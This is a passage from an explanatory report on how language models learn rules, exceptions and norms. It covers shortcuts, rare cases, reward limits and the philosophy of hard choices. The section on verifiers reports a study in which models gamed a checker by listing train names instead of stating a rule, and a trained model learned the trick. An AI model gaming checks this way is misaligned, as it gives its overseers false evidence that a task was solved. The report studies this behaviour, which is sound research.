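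Allen-Zhu also remarks that failures in complex reasoning "typically stem from deficiencies in training data, not architectural limitations". The remark appears in the introduction without a measurement, but a later experiment supports it. The experiment trained models with 1.3 billion weights and various architectures on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. The models then read three people's birth years and statements that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Every architecture scored between 30% and 36%, about the same as guessing among the three years. A standard transformer roughly a tenth of the size could follow four links after training on the artificial data. The two tasks use different wording, and 100 billion tokens is little by commercial standards. Still, all the architectures failed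 in the same way and a much smaller transformer did better with suitable data, which is strong evidence that the training data was the main problem.

### Adding a symbolic solver

A more radical change is to combine the network with a symbolic solver, a program that applies exact rules of inference, as in the Prolog version of Alice's tax case. In the permit example, the network would translate each sentence into an entry such as `swap(ann, cara)`. A few lines of code could then track the swaps, even if there were ten million of them.

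A correctly built solver is sound, meaning every conclusion it returns follows from the rules and facts it received. For Horn rules, forward chaining is also complete, meaning it finds every conclusion that follows. More expressive logics have weaker guarantees. In full first-order logic, for example, no program can always establish that a conclusion does not follow.

The case for combining a network with a solver is strongest when a problem needs many dependent steps. The solver can take as many steps as it needs, so the network's fixed number of layers no longer limits the length of the deduction. The network can translate most sentences separately, so translation need not require more layers as the chain of inferences gets longer.

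A solver accepts only formal input, so the network still has to do the translation. A conventional program could translate rules that always followed a fixed template, but statutes do not. Translating them requires deciding what an "unless" applies to, or whether "customer" and "consumer" mean the same person, which takes broad knowledge of language.

A solver will also apply a mistranslated rule as written. If the network leaves out "on an emergency call" when it translates R4 of the park rules, the solver will conclude that an escorted ambulance may enter the flooded park on its way back from lunch. The solver could detect some other mistakes, such as a contradiction or a condition that no rule or fact can satisfy, but this version of R4 has neither problem. Misrecorded facts and wrong rules also caused most of the failures on the hard tax cases.

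### The missing comparison on rules

None of these comparisons of architectures tested obligations, exceptions or statutes. The normative tests described earlier did include Qwen3.5 models, which Merrill and colleagues list as hybrids. Qwen3.5-27B did better on ArgGYM than gpt-oss-120b, a transformer, but the two models also differ in size, training data and post-training, so the gap is only weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

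A controlled test would train a transformer, a hybrid with negative eigenvalues and a looped transformer on the same invented rulebooks, and have them answer without writing out any reasoning. Theory suggests that all three could handle a fully ranked list of rules. The hybrid should do better than the transformer when duties pass from person to person through a long series of swaps, and the looped model should do better on long chains of exceptions if it can run enough loops. If all three answered that the escorted ambulance must stay out of the park, the training data would be the first thing to check.

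## Rare cases and what training teaches

A model that learned the park's rules only from gate records would have few examples of an escorted ambulance arriving during a flood. It might still give the right verdict, depending on what makes the case rare.

A case can be rare because the training data contains few or no examples of it. It can also be rare because it combines familiar facts in an unfamiliar way. The training data may describe thousands of emergencies, floods and escorts, but never all three together. Finally, a case can have an unusual logical form, such as an exception to an exception to an exception, even if every word in it is common. The escorted ambulance is rare in all these senses, but a case can be rare in one sense but not another. For example, few texts mention hovercraft in parks, but applying "no hovercraft may enter" takes one ordinary step.

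Unfamiliar words can cause errors even in ordinary grammatical structures. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) measures how well models judge grammar as the words in a sentence become rarer. On one set of passive sentences, six models that had only been pretrained averaged 91.4% on yes-or-no questions with common words and 76.2% with the rarest. Under another scoring method, accuracy on a different construction rose slightly with rare words, so the errors did not simply reflect a general loss of grammatical ability.

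### The cost of ignoring an exception

Suppose an emergency call, a flood and an escort each occur in 1 case in 50, independently of one another. All three then occur together in 1 case in 50³, or 125,000. A sample of 100,000 cases contains 0.8 of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is

(1 − 1/125,000)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.8) ≈ 45%.

It takes about 375,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing the combination at least once. These figures depend heavily on the conditions being independent. If wardens escorted half of the ambulances that arrived during floods, the combination would occur once in 5,000 cases, and a sample of 100,000 would contain about 20 examples.

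With independent facts, a learner could adopt any of these rules for ambulances:

| Rule | Wrong verdicts per 100,000 cases |
|---|---|
| No ambulance may enter | 1,961 |
| An ambulance may enter on an emergency call | 39 |
| It may enter on an emergency call unless there is a flood | 0.8 |
| The full set of rules | 0 |

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, an average penalty for giving the right answers a low probability. Learning each exception reduces the loss by about a fiftieth as much as learning the one before. Suppose a model is perfect except with escorted ambulances in floods, where it gives the right answer a probability of only 0.1%. Its penalty in those cases is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, but its average penalty over all cases is less than 0.0001, so learning R4 can't reduce the loss by more than that.

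If the sample contains no escorted ambulance in a flood, learning R4 doesn't reduce the training loss. The third rule and the full set fit the data equally well, so which one the learner adopts depends on its inductive bias.

### Many small exceptions

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, studied data with a long tail, meaning many kinds of case that are individually rare but collectively common. Suppose the gate records contain only one escorted ambulance in a flood, and it went in. The learner can't tell from this one example whether the entry is a clerk's mistake, which it should ignore, or a kind of case that will come up again about once in every 100,000.

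Feldman proves that when enough of the data comes from kinds of case with a frequency of around 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, a learner has to memorize examples that are the only one of their kind to get close to the best possible accuracy. It will inevitably memorize some mistakes in the data too. In one calculation, there are 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds of case, and the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and failing to fit them adds about 7 percentage points to the error rate.

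The same holds for a long statute. A thousand exceptions that each decide 1 case in 100,000 together decide 1% of cases, so a model that dismissed every isolated example as noise would make many more mistakes than the park example suggests. But Feldman's argument assumes that the learner can't work out the answer for a rare kind of case from the other data, and someone who has read R4 can.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats knowledge as a collection of separate skills, each of which a network has either learned or not. In this model, networks learn the most frequently useful skills first, and each skill requires some minimum number of examples. If recognizing R4 took 100 examples, a learner would need about 12.5 million gate records.

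Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks of widely varying frequency. Small networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, each one fairly suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly. The average loss can therefore fall smoothly while a rare skill is still completely absent. In the model, the part of the loss that training can still remove is proportional to n^(−α), where n is now the number of skills learned. Michaud and colleagues estimated α at 0.083 for a family of real language models, so doubling the number of skills reduces the removable loss by only about 6%.

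The evidence that real language models learn this way is tentative. Most of the predictions that Michaud and colleagues examined improved at several model sizes, which suggests that each depends on more than one skill. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency only under the simplest training algorithm. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the account ignores how skills build on one another. This matters for exceptions, because R4 is no use to a model that hasn't learned R3. In such cases, frequency and dependence both predict that the model will learn the exception later. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

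Model size also affects whether a model learns skills that are rare in its training data. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) mixed invented tasks into ordinary training text at controlled frequencies. One task was to compare two tokens by their place in a hidden ordering of 100 tokens. They trained models with 4 million to 4 billion weights, and only the larger ones learned the task when it was rare. These models also got unseen pairs right, so they had learned the ordering and not just the examples.

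The likely reason is interference. In simpler experiments, small networks learned a little from each batch of rare examples, then lost it as updates from common tasks changed the same weights. These networks could have learned each task on its own, so expressivity was not the obstacle. Larger networks kept more of what they had learned until the next batch arrived. The language models showed a similar pattern, and did worse when the same number of examples came in widely spaced groups. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding examples of a rare task may be cheaper than building a larger model, but they did not test models anywhere near the size of today's best systems.

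### Familiar facts in a new combination

A learner can sometimes judge a combination correctly without having seen it before. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, proved this for linear models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature of a case. Such a model can learn the contribution of some rare features from a single example each, then make good predictions when several of them appear together for the first time.

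In one experiment, researchers trained image networks to add three handwritten digits, with few nines in the training data. A network that processed each digit separately before combining the results did well on unseen combinations that included a nine. One that processed all three images as a single input did much worse. Here the architecture affected what the networks learned from the same data.

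The park verdict also has an additive form. An ambulance gets 2 points for an emergency call, loses 1 for a flood, gains 1 for an escort, and is admitted if the total is at least 2. This gives the right verdict in all eight rows of the table. But an escort changes the verdict only in the last row, so a learner that never saw that row would have no reason to give any points for an escort. In the digit task, by contrast, a nine adds nine to every sum it appears in.

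Therefore, a learner that knows about emergencies, floods and escorts only separately still needs evidence that an escort overrides the flood rule, such as records of escorted fire engines entering during floods, or the text of R4.

### Shortcuts in place of logic

Networks can learn the wrong method even when examples are plentiful. Zhang, Li and colleagues studied BERT, an early transformer with 12 layers, in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022). They gave it sets of facts and Horn rules, such as "if smart and cautious, sad", and asked whether a given statement followed. They first set BERT's weights by hand so that its layers performed forward chaining, one step per layer. This version solved every problem of up to ten steps.

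They then trained BERT in the usual way on problems of up to six steps. One set of problems came from choosing the facts and rules at random and working out the answers. Another came from choosing the answers first and then finding facts and rules to fit. Both methods could produce any problem in the range, so a network that had learned to reason should do equally well on either. These are the accuracies for problems that needed two and six steps:

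| Training problems | Test problems | Two steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.7% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.3% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 53.0% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Answers first, slightly modified | 92.5% | 55.2% |

BERT had learned statistical clues that worked for one way of generating problems but failed for another. One clue was the number of rules. In the rules-first set, a statement was more likely than not to follow when a problem had over 40 rules. This pattern comes from logic itself, because ordinary logic is monotonic, so extra rules can only add conclusions. Zhang and colleagues could balance the data to remove most of this clue, but they argue that countless others exist and that removing them all is impractical.

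The clues are different for defeasible rules. In the park records, the word "flood" alone predicts "no entry" 99.96% of the time. A network that learned this association would look almost perfect on a random test.

The hand-set weights prove that BERT's architecture could solve these problems, so the model failed because of what it learned. Zhang and colleagues conclude that neural networks in general have difficulty learning to reason from data, which is a broad claim to base on one small model that answered in a single pass. Vompa and Tammet's deeper networks, described above, later did much better on very similar problems.

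### Improbable answers

Language models from the same period were also less accurate when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted this in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoning that pretraining rewards a model for predicting probable text. They tested GPT-4 on tasks with a single correct answer, where probability should make no difference. These included decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, and Pig Latin, a children's game that rearranges the letters of words.

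| Task | Probable or common version | Improbable or rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher (by probability of the answer) | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words (by probability of the answer) | 97% | 53% |
| Encode a message (by probability of the input) | 21% | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin (by how common the variant is) | 42% | 23% |

The cipher also shows the effect of an unfamiliar procedure. A shift of 13 letters appears in online text over 100 times as often as a shift of 12. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 13. With a shift of 12, it turned the same message into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The wrong answer is fluent English, as one would expect if the model produced probable text when it could not decode the message.

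Training for reasoning reduced these effects. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). It formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for the much more common first letters. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also wrote more reasoning when the answer was improbable. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", o1-preview did better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse.

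*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar pull in DeepSeek-R1. The model decoded a cipher correctly but repeatedly doubted the answer because it "does not make sense in English". In 2026, models still had trouble when a detail in a question made the usual answer wrong. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions about errands such as taking a car to be washed nearby. Walking is normally sensible for a short trip, but the car has to be there. Models averaged 40% on questions with unstated physical requirements. The park example has the same structure, and its usual answer is "keep out of floods".

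Models can also fail on altered problems for reasons other than repeating patterns from training. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined GSM-Symbolic, a test that changes the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. For two small models, repeating patterns from training was the only remaining explanation for their lower scores. Other models had trouble with arithmetic on larger numbers or with the required answer format.

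The strongest systems of late 2026 can also reach correct answers that were absent from their training text, such as the solutions to open mathematical problems described above. More reasoning and checking can therefore overcome the tendency to prefer familiar answers, though the older results are a reason to check answers that look unusually natural.

### A bias against sensitive functions

If several rules fit the training data, the architecture can influence which one a model learns. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that transformers have a bias of this kind. The sensitivity of a function f on an input x, written s(x, f), is the number of single bits whose reversal would change the answer. Average sensitivity is the mean over all 2ⁿ inputs of length n:

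as(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σₓ s(x, f)

A function that returns the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1, because only flipping that bit changes the output. Parity has an average sensitivity of n, the maximum, because flipping any bit always changes the output. The average sensitivity of majority grows only in proportion to √n, because flipping one bit changes the output only when the vote is close.

A transformer has trouble making its answer depend on every input bit because attention takes averages. With n bits, changing one of them typically moves an average by about 1/n, and later stages have to magnify this difference to change the answer. They can do so through layer normalization, a standard step that rescales each vector according to how much its entries vary. If the entries are nearly equal, the rescaling greatly magnifies small differences. But a slight change to the weights disrupts this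 magnification.

Hahn and Rofin prove that if a transformer computes parity on long inputs, almost any small change to its weights produces a function with much lower sensitivity. The weights that compute parity therefore lie in a very sharp minimum of the loss, which training is unlikely to find. Recurrent networks learn parity easily, so the difficulty comes from the transformer architecture, which can express parity but makes it hard to learn.

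Their experiments fit the theory. For inputs of 4 to 30 bits, the pit for parity became steeper as the inputs got longer, while those for simpler functions hardly changed. When they trained transformers on part of the table for random functions of ten bits, the transformers filled in the missing rows with answers that made the function less sensitive than the original. A learner that has never seen the last row of the park table is in the same situation.

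The bias has little effect in the park example, however. The eight rows of the full rule's table have sensitivities of 1, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2 and 2, in order. Their average is 1.25, compared with 3 for the parity of three bits. The simpler rule, "enter on an emergency call unless there is a flood", has an average of 1. A preference for low sensitivity therefore favours the simpler rule by only 0.25, and the full rule is far less sensitive than the functions that transformers struggle to learn.

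Longer lists of exceptions need not be more sensitive. Suppose each rule in a ranked list depends on its own fact, and each fact is equally likely to be true or false. The top fact can always matter. The second can matter only when the top rule doesn't apply, which is half the time. The third can matter only when neither of the first two rules applies, which is a quarter of the time, and so on. The average sensitivity is therefore at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which stays below 2 however long the list gets.

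Kövér and colleagues give a different test, which counts the inputs with zero sensitivity, where no single change alters the output. In their setting, functions with too few such inputs are unlearnable at great lengths. Parity and reporting the first bit have none. Majority has exponentially many, and transformers learned it reliably. A ranked list whose verdicts alternate between "yes" and "no" also passes, because sensitivity is zero whenever the first and third rules apply and the second doesn't, which covers an eighth of all inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a transformer learning the list, though it doesn't prove that one will.

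Some legal questions are highly sensitive. If each court in a series of appeals either upholds or reverses the decision below, the final winner depends on whether the number of reversals is odd or even, which is a parity problem. A model can avoid the difficulty by writing down who is winning after each ruling, because each new answer then depends only on the previous answer and one new ruling. Hahn and Rofin found that with such written steps, the loss stayed nearly flat around the solution even for inputs of about 300 bits.

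Their theorem applies only to inputs that grow without bound and to transformers whose positions can all attend to one another, unlike those in most language models. It also describes the shape of the loss, not the path training takes. In earlier experiments that they cite, transformers easily learned to report the first bit despite the theorem of Kövér and colleagues, so such theorems are weak evidence of what happens at ordinary lengths.

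### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to generate the missing cases. If a program produced all eight rows of the park table equally often, about 12,500 of every 100,000 examples would involve an escorted ambulance in a flood. Deveci and colleagues used generated problems to improve a small model's handling of conflicting rules.

Generated problems can contain their own shortcuts, as BERT's did. To reduce this risk, the generator in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) gives properties random names and assigns new names to things in every problem. To make a statement unprovable, it alters a randomly chosen premise of the proof, so that the position of the change isn't a clue. These steps remove known clues, but others may remain. The possible cases are also hard to cover, because 30 yes-or-no facts have more than a billion combinations. And a generator can't produce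 an exception that its designers never thought of.

Reinforcement learning with automatic checking can make better use of rare examples. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies training data in which most solutions to parity problems are short and a few write out the steps. Next-token training alone needs extreme amounts of data or computation to learn parity from this mixture. Reinforcement learning afterwards favours the longer solutions, because they earn more rewards, and the model learns the general method. The paper proves this for a simplified model, provided the share of long solutions isn't exponentially small in the number of bits, so the method still needs some good solutions to start with.

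The checker must also reward the right thing. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule to explain which ones went east, such as "trains with a red car go east". Models from the GPT-5 family sometimes listed the eastbound trains by name instead, which satisfied a checker that only compared labels. GPT-5-mini never did this at its low reasoning setting, but did it 32 times at medium and 84 at high.

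Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of another model with different checkers. The copy trained with the original checker learned to use such lists, but the copy whose checker renamed the trains before testing the rule did not. The study covers only one type of puzzle, but a model asked to infer the rules from the park records could similarly list the number plates of the vehicles that got in. A checker that didn't change the plates before testing would accept the list.

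Stating the rules in the prompt is often simpler. If the prompt includes R4, a model doesn't need to have seen an escorted ambulance in training, because it only has to find the highest-ranked rule that applies, a skill it can learn from other sets of rules. This largely solves the problem of scarce examples, but a model can still have trouble with an unusual logical form, such as nested exceptions, if it hasn't learned how to handle it. BERT relied on shortcuts even though its input contained all the rules.

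Strong associations from training can also compete with the prompt. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes this mathematically. The model associates a cue in the prompt with the tasks that most often accompanied it in training, so a common but irrelevant cue can outweigh a rarer one that the prompt makes decisive. Suppose the training text describes places being closed in a flood 1,000 times as often as it describes escorted ambulances being let in. A model that starts from those odds needs evidence stronger than 1,000 to 1 to reverse them. The words "This beats R3" should be strong enough evidence, if the model gives them full weight.

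## Norms that a single score or a list of rules may not capture

The park rules give a definite verdict in every row of their table, so a model could learn them all from enough examples. Other norms may be harder to put into a form a computer can learn from. Reinforcement learning usually needs a single score for each answer, and automated legal reasoning usually starts from a list of rules. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that certain norms fit neither form, in which case more examples of the same kind would not help.

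### How rewards put answers on one scale

In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives a number R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The system learns a policy, or way of choosing actions, that makes the expected total reward as high as possible. Later rewards usually count for less, so the total is

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state and action, whatever happened earlier.

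Chatbot developers often use a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons to give each answer a score r. In the standard version, which *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) analyses, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

An answer with a one-point lead should therefore win about 73% of comparisons.

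Some preferences do not fit on such a scale. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Such cycles can arise even when every rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks the answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model fitted to these votes would give all three answers the same score and predict an even split for each pair. The same paper proves that, under mild assumptions, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible answers grows.

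A single score cannot represent incomplete preferences. Suppose someone has no preference between A and B, and still has none between A+ and B, where A+ is a slightly improved version of A. If a higher score r means a preference, then r(A) must equal r(B). But A+ is better than A, so r(A+) > r(A) = r(B), which wrongly implies that the person prefers A+ to B.

### Goals that a reward cannot express

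*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney et al., 2021) proves that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward. In one example, a system must choose a different action in each of two states. A robot would face this task if it visited a park's north gate and then its south gate every evening, and had to leave exactly one of them open. Let n and s be the extra rewards, after discounting, for opening the north and south gates instead of locking them. Compared with locking both gates, opening only the north gate earns n more, opening only the south gate earns s more, and opening both earns n + s more. Opening either gate alone must earn more than locking both, so n and s must be positive. But then the robot earns the most by opening both.

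The problem disappears if the robot's state at the south gate records what it did at the north gate, because the reward can then penalize a second open gate. Abel and others later resolved a counterexample by constructing richer states, according to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022). A language model already has such a record because its state is the whole text so far, and a reward model typically scores the complete answer. So this limit matters more for a simple robot than for a chatbot.

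Strict priority among aims is a more serious difficulty. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that when a system has several aims, each with its own reward, a single reward can rank all policies in the desired order only if that order comes from a weighted sum of the separate rewards. An order that puts safety first and uses speed only to break ties does not come from any such sum. Suppose safety has weight w₁ and speed has weight w₂. A policy that is less safe by ε but faster by 1 must still rank lower, so w₁ε has to exceed w₂. Because policies can choose actions at random, ε can be arbitrarily small, so w₂ would have to be zero, and then speed could not break ties.

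This gives a precise form to Sarma's complaint that a large enough gain can outweigh any penalty. But the proof only works if differences in safety can be arbitrarily small. If the smallest possible difference were one in a million and the largest difference in speed were 100, weighting safety more than 100 million times as heavily as speed would produce the right order. Absolute priority is also rarely what people want, since an ambulance service that put avoiding accidents above everything else would never send out an ambulance. It is more reasonable to set a safety threshold and choose the fastest policy that meets it, but Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward generally cannot express this either.

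Some instructions are about what must remain possible, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". The system has to keep a route back open, but it does not have to take it. In a known environment, a designer can write a suitable reward by listing the states that have a way back. But a single reward works in every environment only if the instruction does not really depend on the environment. For example, a self-driving ambulance that had to keep an exit available would need a different reward for each park.

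Skalse and Abate's results assume that the reward must rank every policy correctly, including the bad ones. They also show that a reward can make any one desired policy the best, provided that policy always takes the same action in the same state. They chose the stricter requirement of ranking every policy because training seldom finds the best one, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones.

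### What these limits leave open

Designers can avoid many of these limits by using more than one reward, and Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms that handle strict priorities and thresholds. The rewards must be kept separate, however. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that a weighted sum is still a single scale. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a preference model that represents each answer as a vector. In the simplest case, the answers are arrows from the centre of a circle, and the strength of a preference is the sine of the angle from one arrow to another. Three arrows 120 degrees apart then form a cycle in which each answer beats the next by 0.87.

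A reward used in training also does not limit what the trained model can represent. For example, if a model receives a single score of 1 for each correct verdict about the park and 0 for each wrong one, the model with the highest total always ranks R3 above R2. The reward compares answers, and the priority is part of the rule that produces them. Deveci and colleagues trained a small model with rewards of this kind, and it became much better at building arguments from ranked rules. However, giving correct verdicts is different from obeying a norm, and Sarma's concern still applies when breaking the norm would earn the model a higher reward.

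Models do not always rank moral wrongs on one scale. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short stories and asked which act was morally worse. The acts violated seven principles, including loyalty, fairness and not causing physical harm. They tested each model on 12 sets of pairs, one for each combination of six severity levels and two option orders. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more probable choices fitted some ranking of the seven principles, and in the other 24 they fitted none. Coin tosses would produce a consistent ranking only about 0.2% of the time, so the choices were far from random.

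However, reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the places where it broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Averaging each model's choices over all its sets made four of the five models appear to have nearly the same stable ranking, but for three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets. The models answered without reasoning first, so they might be more consistent if they wrote out their steps. Their sensitivity to the order of the options looks more like a defect than an appreciation of values that resist ranking.

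### Options on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some options have no ranking, even for someone who knows all the facts. In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang gives the example of choosing between lemon sorbet and apple pie. After tasting both, you may find neither tastier. If they were equally tasty, and you like pie better with whipped cream, then adding cream would make the pie tastier than the sorbet. But you may still find neither tastier, so the sorbet and the plain pie were not equally tasty. Missing information cannot explain this, because you are the authority on what tastes good to you.

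Many philosophers would conclude that such options cannot be compared. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, proposes that they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In one example, Chang compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a sculptor so bad that Mozart is clearly more creative, who then improves in tiny steps until he matches Michelangelo. Chang argues that no tiny step could turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable.

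The argument resembles the ancient puzzle in which taking away one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. Chang replies that the argument does not depend on this kind of vagueness, but Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that the reply covers only one of two ways in which vagueness could undermine it. Other philosophers hold that one artist is more creative but nobody can tell which, or that "more creative" is too vague to settle the matter. A designer need not resolve this dispute, because a system that confidently ranks the two artists goes beyond what anyone knows on any of these views.

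In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang asks designers to build systems that recognize hard choices and bring people in to settle them. Chang argues that tossing a coin would be acceptable if the options were incomparable, but not if they were on a par. People can settle such a choice by committing to one option, which gives them a new reason to choose it. According to Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang believes that a machine could predict a person's commitment but could not make it for them. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project to build simplified systems of this kind. In hiring, for example, the system would flag a hard choice between two candidates, and the committee would clarify which values matter most.

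Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, explains why the usual way of handling several aims would not identify hard choices. Engineers often list the Pareto-optimal options, meaning those that no other option beats on one aim without losing on another. But if one aim is dessert, a slice of cake and the prevention of a genocide can both be Pareto-optimal, even though the choice between them is not hard. Wang suggests using several scores that weight the aims slightly differently. If the same option ranks highest on every score, the system prefers it, and if different options rank highest, the choice is hard.

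Suppose a hiring system rates Ana 8 for skill and 4 for experience, and Bo 5 for skill and 7 for experience. One overall score gives skill a weight of 60%, and another gives it 40%.

| Candidate | Skill weighted at 60% | Skill weighted at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Ana, with skill raised to 8.5 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| Bo | 5.8 | 6.2 |

The two scores rank Ana and Bo differently, even if Ana's skill rating is raised to 8.5. Both rank Ana above Bo only when her skill rating passes 9.5. Two ordinary scores can therefore represent preferences that a single score cannot. Wang has not tested the method, and someone still has to decide which weights are acceptable.

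Wang accepts that this criticism may not apply directly to language models, which can discuss a choice and call it hard. They still tend to pick a side. In the medical dilemmas of *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), models usually discussed values that favoured each option, but their recommendations were highly consistent. Wang also argues that behaviour alone cannot distinguish hard choices from equality or uncertainty. But a tester could check for equality by improving one option slightly and asking again, since the improvement should settle a choice between equal options. Uncertainty is harder to exclude, because a small improvement may also fail to settle the choice for someone who does not know which option is better.

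Some developers write down a model's values as principles in plain language. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that this does not avoid the problem, because applying the principles still requires weighing them against each other. But developers can also write a principle instructing the model to leave a hard choice to the user.

### When the rules run out

The park's first rule is adapted from an example by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who asked in 1958 whether a rule against vehicles in a park applies to bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. A general word such as "vehicle" has clear cases, but also borderline cases that the rule does not settle. Hart called this open texture in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He argued that longer rules would not remove the problem, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they would want in cases they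 never imagined. A judge has to choose in borderline cases, usually with the rule's purpose in mind. A model that bans roller skates has therefore not misapplied R1, but it would be wrong to present the ban as the only possible reading.

Jonathan Dancy's particularism is a more radical challenge to rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, its boldest form holds that there are no defensible moral principles, while a more cautious form holds that good moral judgment does not depend on them. The encyclopedia's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* compares Dancy's view with the middle position of the earlier philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross accepted general principles about what counts for or against an act, which Dancy doubts, but did not try to write exceptionless principles for what to do overall.

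Dancy's main premise is that a fact can be a reason for an act in one case and not in another. Borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if they stole it from a library. This premise alone does not rule out a complete list of rules. In the park example, an escort matters only when there is both an emergency and a flood, yet four rules capture this exactly. Particularists also need to show that no list of conditions could be complete.

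Dancy suggested that neural networks could help explain how people judge cases without principles. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, the philosopher Marcello Guarini questioned this suggestion by training simple recurrent networks to classify situations as morally permissible or impermissible. The networks learned to place similar cases close together in their internal states. Guarini found that general standards about what counts for or against an act helped explain this arrangement. Learning from cases without written rules may therefore still produce something like principles.

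In its weaker form, the claim that some norms resist codification means only that no list short enough for a person to read could capture them. That would count against hand-written rules and in favour of neural networks, which can learn from cases and store what they learn in billions of weights. DiSorbo and colleagues' experiment fits this view, since training on people's decisions brought models closer to human judgments about unwritten exceptions. But nobody can check billions of weights line by line, as they could a short list of rules.

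A stronger claim is that no finite procedure gives the right verdict in every case. If so, no computer of any architecture could always follow the norm. But people have finite brains and learn from a limited number of cases, so it would be hard to explain how they follow it. A large enough network could store a verdict for every case up to a given length, so the difficulty would be learning those verdicts. If no pattern connected them, neither a person nor a network could use familiar cases to judge new ones.

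### Commitment and responsibility

A further argument concerns what it takes to be answerable for a judgment. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that transformer-based systems cannot be morally responsible. The argument has four premises:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Making commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own.
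3. An agent with these abilities has the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither ability.

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A person's thought that there is a dog in the yard means something to that person, while a thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. Keshet calls the thought's intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived, and holds that language models have only the derived kind. Keshet argues that the models only reproduce statistical patterns in language, and that random variation between their answers is not choice. On this view, a chain of thought is only more text produced in the same way.

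The first three premises draw on established views about responsibility, so most of the dispute is likely to concern the fourth. Functionalists believe that mental states depend on how a system is organized, whatever it is made of. Keshet replies that producing the same outputs from the same inputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists also care about the organization between input and output, which this reply does not address. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, so calling a model's operation statistical is not enough to show that the model lacks it. Describing a brain as cells exchanging signals would not settle whether the person has commitments either.

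Keshet's account of training also leaves out reinforcement learning, which trains models on answers they have sampled themselves. Keshet claims that models learn only to predict the next token in human text, and that sampling plays no part in training. Reinforcement learning does not prove that models can make commitments, but an argument about current models needs to account for it.

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not imply that models will make mistakes about norms. Keshet accepts that people can judge a model's outputs as correct or incorrect. Tax software can calculate a bill correctly without being responsible for it, and an accountant who is responsible for a bill can still get it wrong.

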